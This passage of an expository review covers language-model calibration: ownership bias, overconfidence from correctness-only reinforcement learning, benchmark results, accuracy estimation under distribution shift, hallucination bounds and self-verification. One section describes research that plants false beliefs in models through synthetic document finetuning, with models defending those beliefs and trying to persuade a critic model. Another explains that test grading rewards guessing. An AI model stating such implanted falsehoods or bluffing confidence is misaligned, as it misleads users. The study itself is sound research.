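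Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found what they call ownership bias. They presented the same answer either as the model's own reply or as a suggestion from the user. On average, the assistants' stated confidence was 18 points higher and P(True) was 16 points higher when the answer appeared as their own, although the reasons for believing it were the same. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it was reduced the miscalibration without retraining.

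Reinforcement learning can also make models overconfident. In this kind of training, a model tries many problems, and the training procedure makes rewarded outputs more likely. For mathematics and programming, developers often give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model considers two answers to a certain kind of question, and the first is right 60% of the time and the second 40%. If it gave each answer in proportion to its chance of being right, its average reward would be:

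0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

If the model always gave the first answer, its average reward would be 0.6. Training on this reward therefore raises the probability of the first answer towards 100%, although that answer is right only 60% of the time.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, give a general proof of this effect, which assumes that nothing else in the training rewards variety in the model's outputs. They also observed the effect in Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters. During reinforcement learning, the model's average confidence on a mathematics competition rose from about 88% to more than 98%. Accuracy improved too, but a measure that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This increase is modest compared with the model's initial overconfidence, and it comes from one model and one set of problems.

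Models trained to reason at length before answering are not always the most overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked models to guess how long people would live and to state the chance that each guess was close. The five reasoning models were 53.5% confident on average, and their guesses had a 54.2% chance of being close. Six ordinary chat models were 66.5% confident on average, with a 52.8% chance of being close.

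These findings are compatible because the reward affects the probabilities of a model's answers, while a reasoning model can use the text it writes before answering to judge how hard the question is. The comparison by Michael and colleagues also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models differ in many other ways. These findings don't show that reinforcement learning always damages stated confidence, but rewarding only correctness gives a model no incentive to report doubt. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) therefore argues that developers have to train for calibration separately.

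### How well calibrated are recent models?

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier on six sets of questions, following a plan they had registered in advance. On average, the models were 88% confident in their preferred answers and right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions, such as logic problems from the law school admission test. On easier science questions and reading exercises, most of them were underconfident. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect.

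The questions about lifespans let the researchers vary the difficulty without changing the subject. They gave each model a person's sex and current age, and asked it to guess the age at which the person would die and to give the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculated the true probability from US government life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models were 34.2% confident on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. The models reduced their confidence for harder questions, but not by enough.

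A model will show the hard–easy effect if its confidence changes too little with the difficulty of the question. Suppose a model is 85% confident in every answer, and gets 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right. It will be 10 points underconfident on the easy questions and 25 points overconfident on the hard ones. On a test with the right mix of easy and hard questions, it would appear perfectly calibrated.

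ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 new multiple-choice questions about spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words in well-known books, and facts that the models had no way to know. The table gives some of the results. Its last column shows the Brier score that each would have had by stating its average accuracy for every answer.

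| | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 7 points | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 9 points | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 5 points | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 7 points | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 34 points | 0.367 | 0.247 |

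The first four had much better Brier scores than they would have had by stating their averages, so their confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Flash-Lite's score was worse than it would have been by stating its average. The volunteer gained the most from varying confidence between questions, but was only one person, with internet access and exactly one minute per question.

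ffrench-Constant and colleagues call Claude Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated model because it had the lowest Brier score. That score also rewards accuracy and discrimination, and GPT-5 Standard had a very slightly lower calibration error, although the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

The best models also recognised many questions that they could not answer, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. On questions like this, the models often stated 25% confidence, which is right for a blind guess among four options, although some of them guessed correctly more often than that. Ignorance is easier to notice on these questions than on ones that look answerable.

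Newer models can still be very overconfident. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models tools for searching a collection of invented financial documents and asked them 41 questions, three times each. The models searched either a collection with only the documents they needed or one that also had many irrelevant documents. Most of the models also took an easier test of reading charts. The table shows average stated confidence and accuracy for two of the models. The average confidence figures for the document test are calculated from Sánchez's confidence bands.

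| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol: stated | GPT-5.6 Sol: right | Fable 5: stated | Fable 5: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | 97.9% | 97.1% | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Relevant documents only | 98.5% | 82.9% | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| All documents | 97.7% | 78.9% | 88.2% | 80.5% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on the charts, but its confidence stayed near 98% when its accuracy dropped by 18 points. The average confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 also changed very little, and the model went from 8 points underconfident on the charts to 8 points overconfident on the full collection. For both models, calibration on one task was therefore a poor predictor of calibration on the next.

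Fable 5 was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at identifying its weakest answers. In the full collection, Fable 5 gave six answers a confidence below 60%, and only one of them was right. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of at least 90%, so a user could learn little from differences in its confidence.

Sánchez's figures probably exaggerate the overconfidence, because the automatic grader sometimes rejected correct answers that used an unexpected format for a date or an amount of money. Across all six models, when an answer marked wrong came with a stated confidence, that confidence was 80% or more in 72% of cases. A provisional regrading reduced this share to about 50%. The test was also small, and its only author works for the company that built it. Even so, many confident errors remained under every grading method Sánchez tried.

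### Does self-assessment get worse on unfamiliar questions?

On ordinary trivia, stated confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones very well. Meyer and colleagues tested two models on the same 99 questions and found that stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. Agreement among three extra samples was a weaker signal, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. A model can also discriminate well and still be miscalibrated. When the researchers asked DeepSeek afterwards for the probability that each answer was true, the AUROC was still 0.920, but its average confidence was 78% when it was right 91% of the time.

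These figures rest on only nine errors by one model and eight by the other. With nine errors, each wrong answer accounts for a ninth of the AUROC, so greater confidence in just one of them could have lowered it by as much as 11 points. The researchers rechecked every answer that the automatic scoring had marked wrong, and found that several were right. They didn't recheck the answers marked right, so some of those may be wrong.

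Kapikiran and colleagues tested whether models' self-assessment gets worse as questions become more specialised. They ran five models of different sizes on three sets of questions: TruthfulQA, MMLU and MedMCQA, which comes from medical entrance exams. The table shows the P(True) results for GPT-4.1 and Ministral-3-3B, the smallest model in the study.

| Questions | GPT-4.1: accuracy | GPT-4.1: AUROC | Ministral: accuracy | Ministral: AUROC |
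|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 65% | 0.71 | 36% | 0.57 |
| MMLU | 56% | 0.62 | 35% | 0.67 |
| MedMCQA | 42% | 0.64 | 20% | 0.65 |

Both models were much less accurate on the medical questions, but their ability to rank their answers did not show the same drop. Ministral was less than half as accurate as GPT-4.1 on these questions, yet ranked its own answers about equally well. Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that a model need not be highly capable to assess its answers, and that self-assessment still works on specialised subjects.

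The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. The paper bases its claim of stability on whichever of nine scoring methods worked best for each model and set of questions, but somebody using a model on a new subject wouldn't know in advance which method would work best. Self-assessment also held steady at a fairly low level, with every AUROC in the table closer to 0.5, or chance, than to 1. The subjects differed in more than specialisation, since TruthfulQA consists of questions that tempt people into popular errors. Koriat found that people were worse than chance at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on questions of that type.

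Kapikiran and colleagues call their measure "calibration-AUC", but it is an ordinary AUROC, which measures discrimination, not calibration. It can stay the same while calibration gets much worse. Suppose a model uses only two levels of confidence, 94% and 50%. On any subject, it gives the higher level to 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The table shows the results if it gets 80 out of 100 general questions right but only 20 out of 100 specialised ones.

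| | General questions | Specialised questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given 94% confidence | 68, of which 64 are true (94%) | 32, of which 16 are true (50%) |
| Answers given 50% confidence | 32, of which 16 are true (50%) | 68, of which 4 are true (6%) |
| AUROC | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 points | 44 points |

The model is perfectly calibrated on the general questions and 44 points overconfident on the specialised ones, although its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well on both. Someone with time to check only the least certain answers could therefore use its confidence to choose them on either subject. But a person who accepts every answer with confidence above 90% would be safe on the general questions and wrong half the time on the specialised ones.

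This helps reconcile the study with reports that self-assessment deteriorates under distribution shift. Ovadia and colleagues' finding, as Garg and colleagues describe it, was about calibration, which Kapikiran and colleagues did not measure. But discrimination may also deteriorate under a shift. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* cites earlier work in which self-assessment was informative on familiar data but less so on unfamiliar data.

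Corrections for miscalibration sometimes work on new subjects. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) fitted a calibration curve for each model, using questions from one of three collections. They then used the curve to rewrite the model's answers with suitably cautious or confident wording. A curve fitted on one collection reduced calibration error on each of the other two by between 12% and 62%, averaged over five models.

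Yeh and colleagues explain that a correction learned on one subject can help on another if the model errs in the same direction on both. If the model is overconfident on both, lowering its confidence helps, even if the amount is not quite right. The hard–easy effect suggests that a correction learned on hard questions could fail on easy ones, because it would lower confidence that may already be too low. To predict whether a correction will help, users need to know something about the model's accuracy on the new questions.

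### Why unlabelled questions cannot reveal a model's accuracy

Users often have many new questions but not the correct answers. Garg and colleagues proved that nobody can work out a model's accuracy from such data without assumptions about how the new cases differ from the old ones.

A hypothetical program answers "flu" if a patient has a fever and "cold" otherwise. Its developers tested it on 1,000 patients, half with flu and half with colds. Of the flu patients, 375 had a fever. None of the patients with colds did. The program therefore missed 125 cases of flu and was right 87.5% of the time.

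The next winter, 600 of 1,000 new patients have a fever, up from 375. Nobody has tested them for flu, and the rise has at least two possible explanations. One is that flu has become more common but still causes a fever in 75% of cases. The other is that flu is no more common, but people without a fever have started to stay at home. In that case, 20% of the patients who do come in without a fever have flu, as before.

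| New patients | More flu | Fewer visits without a fever |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, with flu | 600 | 600 |
| No fever, with flu | 200 | 80 |
| No fever, with a cold | 200 | 320 |
| Program's accuracy | 80% | 92% |

In both worlds, the only information the program receives is that 600 patients have a fever and 400 do not. It gives the same 1,000 diagnoses, but makes 200 errors in one world and 80 in the other. Its developers can't tell from the new data whether it has become more or less accurate than it was in their test.

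The program's confidence cannot settle the question either, because it depends only on the patients' symptoms. Suppose the program is 80% confident when it diagnoses a cold. That is the right level if fewer people without a fever are coming in, since 320 of the 400 patients without a fever have colds. But if flu has become more common, only half of the patients without a fever have colds, and the program is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Any other fixed level of confidence would also be wrong in at least one of these cases.

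The same holds for a language model. The probability of its answer, the confidence it states, the agreement among its samples and the output of a probe all depend only on the question and the model. If the same model were asked the same questions in two worlds with different true answers, all four methods would give the same results in both.

Garg and colleagues state the general result in terms of an input x, such as a patient's symptoms, and its true answer y. Suppose someone knows the complete distribution of inputs and answers in the old setting, p_s(x, y), and the distribution of inputs in the new one, p_t(x). She can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier in the new setting if and only if this knowledge, together with her assumptions about the shift, leaves only one possibility for p_t(y | x), the probability of each true answer given each input in the new setting. Anyone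 who knew p_t(y | x) could also construct the best possible classifier for that setting by choosing the most probable answer to every input. Estimating accuracy is therefore, in general, as hard as finding the best classifier.

The developers could make the right estimate if they knew which explanation of the new patients was correct. Researchers call the first label shift, in which the answers become more or less common but each answer still produces the same mixture of inputs. The second is covariate shift, in which the mixture of inputs changes but each input still has the same chance of each answer. A method that gives the right estimate under one assumption can give the wrong one under the other. Without any assumption about what changed, the developers can't rule out that a new illness is causing all 600 fevers, in which case the program would be wrong about every one.

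Estimates may still work in practice despite the theorem. Garg and colleagues also propose a method called average thresholded confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. If the model was right in 90% of old cases and its confidence was above 0.7 in 90% of them, the threshold is 0.7. If its confidence is above 0.7 in only 75% of new cases, the method estimates its accuracy on them at 75%.

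In tests on images and text, including blurred pictures and new collections of familiar objects, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. It works when a model's confidence falls along with its accuracy, as often happens with blurred pictures. The method would give the same estimate in both of the flu program's worlds, so it would be wrong in at least one. To find out which world they were in, the developers would have to test some of the patients without a fever.

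## How does a narrow training corpus affect a model's judgement of its own outputs?

A model's training text contains some evidence about what the model has missed. If many facts in the corpus appear only once, its source probably contains many more that the corpus left out. This evidence doesn't show whether the source is accurate, and a model trained on a consistent set of false documents can keep affirming their claims even when a user asks it to look for mistakes.

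### Estimating what a corpus leaves out

Suppose a researcher draws 10,000 statements at random from a large archive, and 1,200 of them give a fact that appears nowhere else in her sample. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is that about 12% of further statements from the archive will be new to her:

1,200 / 10,000 = 12%

To see why, suppose she removes each statement in turn and checks whether the other 9,999 contain its fact. For 1,200 of the 10,000 statements, they don't. The next statement she draws is in much the same position as a removed one, so it has about a 12% chance of containing a new fact. For n draws, the error in this estimate is usually at most about 1/√n, which is one percentage point here.

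The estimate applies only to further draws from the same archive. Her sample would look the same even if another archive consisted entirely of facts she has never seen. An almanac reader who has met every fact in her book several times would get an estimate of zero, which would be correct for the almanac but would not measure how much of the rest of meteorology she has yet to see. A reader also runs out of new facts sooner in a small source than in a large one, so a narrow corpus can look more complete than a broad one.

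The estimate counts new facts whether or not they are true, so it would still be 12% if all 10,000 statements were false. Copying can also distort it. If the sample contained a second copy of every page, no fact would appear only once and the estimate would fall to zero, although the researcher would have learned nothing more.

### Why a model that fits its corpus makes false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to show that a model can be expected to make false statements even if everything in its corpus is true. Their result covers arbitrary facts, which no rule determines. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year *The Shining* was published, which a model can learn only from text that mentions it. But a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic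 can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the two numbers together.

Kalai and Vempala consider a model that writes without a prompt and is calibrated in a special sense. Its probabilities have to match how often statements occur in the source, not how often its answers are true. For example, if it produces each of a group of statements with a probability of one in a million, those statements must, on average, each make up a millionth of what the source produces. In words, their result is:

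rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

The corrections are small if the corpus is large and plausible falsehoods far outnumber facts. The result holds with high probability if the corpus gives no strong clue about which unseen statements are true.

In the archive example, about 12% of what the source produces is missing from the corpus. A calibrated model must therefore give about 12% of its probability to statements missing from the corpus, but it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. If there are 1,000 plausible falsehoods for every unseen fact, nearly all of that 12% will go to falsehoods.

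A model could avoid all false statements by only repeating its corpus, but it would then give 100% of its probability to statements that make up only 88% of the source. It would be miscalibrated by at least 12 points, which is enough to reduce the lower bound to zero.

How often a model has to make things up therefore depends on the type of fact. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about who ate what for lunch, and where, appear only once. If so, about half of a calibrated model's statements about such lunches would be false. References to published articles usually appear in several places, so the theorem does not imply that a model will invent them, although models do. The paper also shows that a nearly calibrated model's rate of false statements need not exceed the share of facts that appear only once in its training data.

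Later work supports the general relationship more than the exact formula. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the bound becomes uninformative when the corpus is too large compared with the number of possible unseen statements, though a version with an extra assumption avoids this. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship on trained models and found that the coefficients varied a lot with the model and the data, so it drew only qualitative conclusions.

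For a narrow corpus, the bound can be misleadingly low. A model trained on one repetitive almanac might rarely need to invent anything when writing more almanac text. But users can ask it about anything, and Kalai and Vempala expect false statements to be even more common when prompts differ from the training text.

### A gap in the corpus need not cause overconfidence

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, a model with no training beyond that corpus should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of birthdays seen once indicates how many others the corpus has missed, so the model's errors are not necessarily on the ones seen once.

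The paper also connects making false statements with failing to recognise them. Its recognition test mixes valid statements and errors in equal numbers, and the model accepts a statement if it gives it a high enough probability. The connection is:

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes in the test − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of possible errors, and δ measures miscalibration at the probability threshold that separates accepted statements from rejected ones.

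Suppose a model has to name the birthday of someone its corpus never mentions. There is one valid date and there are 364 wrong ones, so V/E is 1/364. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the test's threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date. It is then right about all the errors and wrong about all the valid statements, which make up half the test. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero, and the bound is:

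2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0 = 99.7%

The model will in fact name a wrong date 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

This model is almost always wrong, but it is not overconfident, because it gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is also that date's chance of being right. Anyone who looked at its probabilities, or asked it the same question several times, could see that it was guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time, which showed that it didn't know.

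Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1/365 chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model had more than a 50% chance of being right. They recommend scoring the most widely used tests differently, because a few extra tests for false statements would not outweigh the many that reward guessing.

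When a training corpus doesn't cover a question, the model's probabilities can still indicate that it lacks the answer, but they are less likely to flag a wrong answer that the corpus repeats.

### Training a model on false documents

Researchers have tested what happens in that case by training models on falsehoods. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) began with a detailed description of a world in which a false claim was true, such as one where gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law. A language model then planned, wrote and revised many types of documents that might exist in that world. In the main experiments, the researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 such documents for each claim, as if they were ordinary training text.

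The trained models usually answered open questions as though the false claim were true. In a harder test, the researchers gave a model descriptions of the true and false versions and asked which was more likely to be true. The models were better at identifying the truth in this test, especially when the false claim was implausible. The model trained on cubic gravity used the false law to solve a physics problem but rejected it when given both laws.

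Wang and colleagues warned the models that their recent training had included something false and told them to reason from first principles, but this made them only slightly more likely to recognise the truth. Even a full description of the true version in the prompt changed the models' open-ended answers only modestly, though it led them to choose the true option in multiple-choice questions.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested these beliefs more rigorously. For each of 24 false claims of varying plausibility, they trained a copy of Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 false documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then asked the models to find the mistake in a text that repeated the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.

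The models kept most of their false beliefs, and some tried to persuade the other model that it was mistaken. When Slocum and colleagues put a false claim in the prompt instead, the model often abandoned it under the same pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) similarly found that even a model trained to accept facts supplied in its prompt resisted push-back less well than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

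The table shows how Slocum and colleagues' results depended on the type of claim. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which they taught a smaller model 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and trained probes to tell true statements from false ones.

| Type of false claim | Example | Did models usually find the mistake when asked? | Could a probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No | No |
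| Event before that text ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | No | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | No | Usually |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | More often | Usually |

Each probe had outcome feedback that the model lacked when it assessed its own answers, so the probes' success doesn't mean that the models represented internally which claims were false. The probes may also have picked up on the documents' style, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

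Longer reasoning also made almost no difference to whether a model accepted false claims it had been trained on. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before answering, on six false claims. They then made it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning and told it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable. In one case, Qwen's reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still settled on the 450°F it had learned from the false documents. The models rarely reversed a conclusion they had reached early in their reasoning.

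The main exceptions were claims that conflicted with much of the model's other knowledge. Cubic gravity contradicts the textbook physics of orbits, whereas almost nothing else depends on whether a golfer turned down an offer. Even these models had learned from a broad range of web text before they saw the false documents. A model trained only on text from a world with cubic gravity would have no inverse-square textbooks for comparison, so it would probably be worse at finding the mistake, although neither study tested such a model.

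The results also depend on how far a false claim spreads through a model's other beliefs. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that a model with three billion parameters changed related beliefs in the expected direction, but also changed unrelated ones. A model with eight billion parameters left unrelated beliefs alone more reliably, but sometimes changed related ones only weakly. Related beliefs that stay the same can still contradict the false claim and give the model a reason to doubt it, which it loses if they change too.

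Models can be swayed by repetition of a single source, like the people who found one economist almost as convincing as four. Wang and colleagues found that, on their hardest test, training on many rewordings of one description worked about as well as training on varied documents. However, Slocum and colleagues found that variety made models more likely to apply the false claim they were trained on to new tasks.

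These experiments mainly measured which version of the facts a model's answers matched, not how confident it was. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which repeats some of Wang and colleagues' work, adds that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. The gravity example supports this, since the same model used a law in one setting and rejected it in another. A user who saw only its answers to physics problems would have had no sign that it could identify the mistake.

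### Learning which sources to believe

A model might protect itself from false documents by learning which sources to trust. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested whether ordinary training can teach this. They gave famous people made-up names, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions, which stated who each name referred to, and on question-answer pairs, which gave facts about the person, such as that xyz was a queen.

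Each definition began with one of two tags, random strings of letters that stood for two sources. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers, while those with the second tag never did. For instance, "abc" might be defined as Socrates after the second tag when the answers about abc described somebody else.

The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new names, without any questions about them. Each definition's tag was the only clue to whether it was right. When they later asked about the new names, the model made more use of definitions with the first tag, whose definitions had been right before. It had learned to do this without being told what the tags meant.

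Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how well the tags predicted whether a definition agreed with the questions and answers. When each tag was right half the time, the model treated the two sources alike and learned more from the definitions that agreed. When the first tag was right 95% of the time and the second only 5%, the model learned more from the first source's wrong definitions than from the second source's right ones. This resembles the almanac reader who trusted her neighbour less for contradicting the almanac, except that the model had some evidence for preferring the first source.

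For a model to learn which source to trust, its training text must therefore contain sources that disagree and something to check them against. A corpus with two almanacs and many newspaper reports of the weather could teach a model which almanac to believe. If the corpus contained only one almanac, the model would have no second almanac to compare it with. If it contained both almanacs but no weather reports, the model could learn that they disagreed, but not which was right.

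Even with that contrast, the model learns which source agrees with the rest of the corpus, whether or not that source is accurate. If the answers to the questions had been wrong, the same training would have favoured the source that shared their errors. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could come to trust conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings in this way if they were widespread enough in its training data.

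The effect was small, though stronger in larger models, and first became noticeable at about one billion parameters. The experiments used artificial data. When asked directly for the person behind a new name, the model did better with definitions that carried a third, unfamiliar tag than with those from the source that had always been right, which remains hard to explain. The experiments show that a model can learn to favour one source over another, but not that it can work out how much trust each one deserves.

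### Models trained only on old or specialised text

Researchers can study narrow experience more directly by controlling a model's whole corpus. Several projects have built models from historical text, including Ranke-4B, Mr. Chatterbox and Machina Mirabilis. GPT-1905 has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on books and newspapers from before 1905, so its training text doesn't cover special relativity. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released a larger model, talkie, in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931.

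The project's announcement, *Introducing talkie*, points out that modern models are all closely related because they learned, directly or indirectly, from the web. Some of what researchers believe about language models in general may therefore be true only of models trained on the web. That could include beliefs about how well models judge their own answers.

The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model, talkie, describes a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. These predictions are wrong, but they don't show the model is overconfident. A careful person in 1930 might also have thought another world war unlikely, and one surprising event can't show whether that person was overconfident. To measure talkie's calibration, researchers would need its confidence in many answers.

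The project has made such an experiment easier by providing a second model for comparison. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, this modern model has the same design and used the same amount of computation in training. Researchers could ask both models three types of multiple-choice questions.

| Type of question | Example | What text from before 1931 contains | Suitable confidence for talkie |
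|---|---|---|---|
| Already settled | Who won the Battle of Waterloo? | The right answer, many times | High |
| Not yet known | What does a transistor do? | Nothing | Close to a blind guess |
| Often answered wrongly | Do continents move? | Mostly the wrong answer, with some dissent | Moderate |

Researchers could measure confidence as the probability that each model gives to its chosen answer, then compare calibration and discrimination on each type of question. On unknown questions with four options, talkie's confidence should fall to about 25%. If it stayed as high as on the settled questions, it would not reflect the limits of talkie's knowledge.

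The question about continents tests whether talkie's confidence reflects disagreement in its corpus. In 1930, most geologists rejected the idea that continents move, but a few defended it. A model trained on both sides of the dispute might give the wrong answer with some doubt. If the corpus had included only the majority's textbooks, it would have provided little basis for doubt.

The twin would help separate the effects of old text from the effects of the model's size and design. If both models were equally overconfident on settled questions, talkie's narrow corpus would be an unlikely cause. But many of the later questions would be easier for the twin, and models tend to be more overconfident on hard questions. Researchers should therefore also compare the two models on sets of questions that are equally hard for them, including questions for the twin about events after its own training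 text ends.

The base version of talkie would be better to test than the chat version. The developers trained the chat version further with a language model as judge, which could have introduced modern knowledge. Researchers would also have to check the corpus for later text, such as a recent preface to an old book.

Questions about future events would need particular care because their answers are not independent. The outbreak of war in 1939, for example, affected elections, borders, prices and inventions for years afterwards. If talkie wrongly predicted peace, it might get a hundred questions about the 1940s wrong for the same reason. Using models whose training text ends in different years, such as GPT-1905 and talkie, would make the results depend less on a single war.

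The same design would work for a model trained on one specialist field. Kapikiran and colleagues tested broadly trained models on medical questions, so their results don't show how a model trained only on medical text would judge its answers about law. Researchers could train one model on medical text and an otherwise identical one on a general corpus, then ask both about medicine, neighbouring subjects such as biology, and distant ones such as law. They could also add a small amount of legal text to the medical corpus to see whether the model became better at recognising legal questions it couldn't answer, or just more confident about all legal questions.

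## Can a reasoner catch its own errors by checking its work?

A person who checks her own work can often find a slip, such as a miscopied digit. She is much less likely to find an error that comes from a false belief, because she will rely on the same belief when she checks. The language models that Slocum and colleagues trained on false documents had this problem when asked to find the mistake in a text. Self-checking works best when it draws on something other than the knowledge that produced the answer.

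### When checking is easier than answering

Suppose someone has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. She may try many divisions before she finds 83 and 97, but she can check that answer with one multiplication. The check would work just as well if she had guessed the numbers.

Every line of a formal proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Finding a proof can take years, but a short program can check each line without any information about how someone thought of it.

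*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) uses three kinds of problem whose solutions are easy to check. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4, which can be checked by doing the arithmetic. In graph colouring, the solver colours the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour, and a checker only has to look at each link once. In planning, a checker follows the proposed actions in order to see whether each is allowed and whether they reach the goal.

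Some questions have no shortcut for checking the answer. Someone who remembers the novel *The Shining* as coming out in 1979, rather than 1977, can check the date only by consulting her memory again, unless she has a copy of the book. An almanac reader has the same problem if he checks a forecast by rereading the page.

Many checks catch some errors and miss others. A shopkeeper who works out a bill twice will usually catch a random slip, because she is unlikely to make the same one again. But if the bill includes 7 × 8 and she believes that is 54, she will get the same wrong total both times and become more confident in it.

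### Programs that test themselves

In 1990, the computer scientists Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed that a user can test certain programs while knowing almost none of the right answers. Take a program P that should multiply a whole number x by 7 and give the remainder after dividing by 101, written 7x mod 101. Its inputs run from 0 to 100. If P is correct, then for any two inputs x and y:

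P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y)

Both additions are also mod 101. For example, P(20) should be 39, P(30) should be 8 and P(50) should be 47, which is 39 + 8. The user picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and checks the sum without having to multiply by 7 herself.

If the sum is wrong, at least one of the three answers is wrong. But a program that computes 8x mod 101 passes every time, and so does one that always prints 0. Exactly 101 programs pass every possible test, one for each multiplier from 0 to 100. To tell them apart, the user needs one correct answer from a source other than the program. If she knows that P(1) should be 7, she can rule out the other 100.

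A program that passes nearly all possible tests must be right on nearly all inputs for some multiplier. If it fails a share d of all possible tests, and d is below 2/9, it agrees with one of the 101 multipliers on at least a share 1 − 2d of inputs. So a program that disagrees with every multiplier on more than 10% of inputs has a more than 5% chance of failing each random test, and a less than 1% chance of passing 100 of them.

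The user can even correct some of the program's errors. Suppose P is wrong on 1% of its inputs, and 20 is one of them. Running P(20) again gives the same wrong answer. Instead, she picks a random number r and computes:

P(20 + r) − P(r)

If both values are right, the difference is 7 × 20 mod 101, the correct answer. Since r is random, each of the two inputs is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so each value has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the difference is wrong at most 2% of the time. This limit is higher than P's average error rate, but it holds for every input, including the ones P always gets wrong. If she repeats the calculation with five random values of r and takes the majority answer, she will be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. She should find P(1) this way too, in case 1 is an input P gets wrong.

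The method works because choosing r at random makes it a matter of chance whether a check hits one of the program's fixed errors, so repeated checks are independent. It also needs a mathematical law that links the answers, and publication dates have no such law. Even with the law, the user can only make the program apply the multiplier it mostly uses more consistently. If P computes 8x on 99% of its inputs, the correction will produce 8x on nearly all of them.

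### Testing a language model by the relations between its answers

A language model's answers should also be consistent with each other. If a model accepts a claim, it should reject the claim's denial, and its answer to a factual question should not change because the user mentions an opinion. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures are visible only when someone compares a model's answers, and that developers should train models to be consistent. In the simplest version, a pair of answers scores −1 if the questions are related and the answers are inconsistent, and 0 otherwise, so calculating the score doesn't require an answer key.

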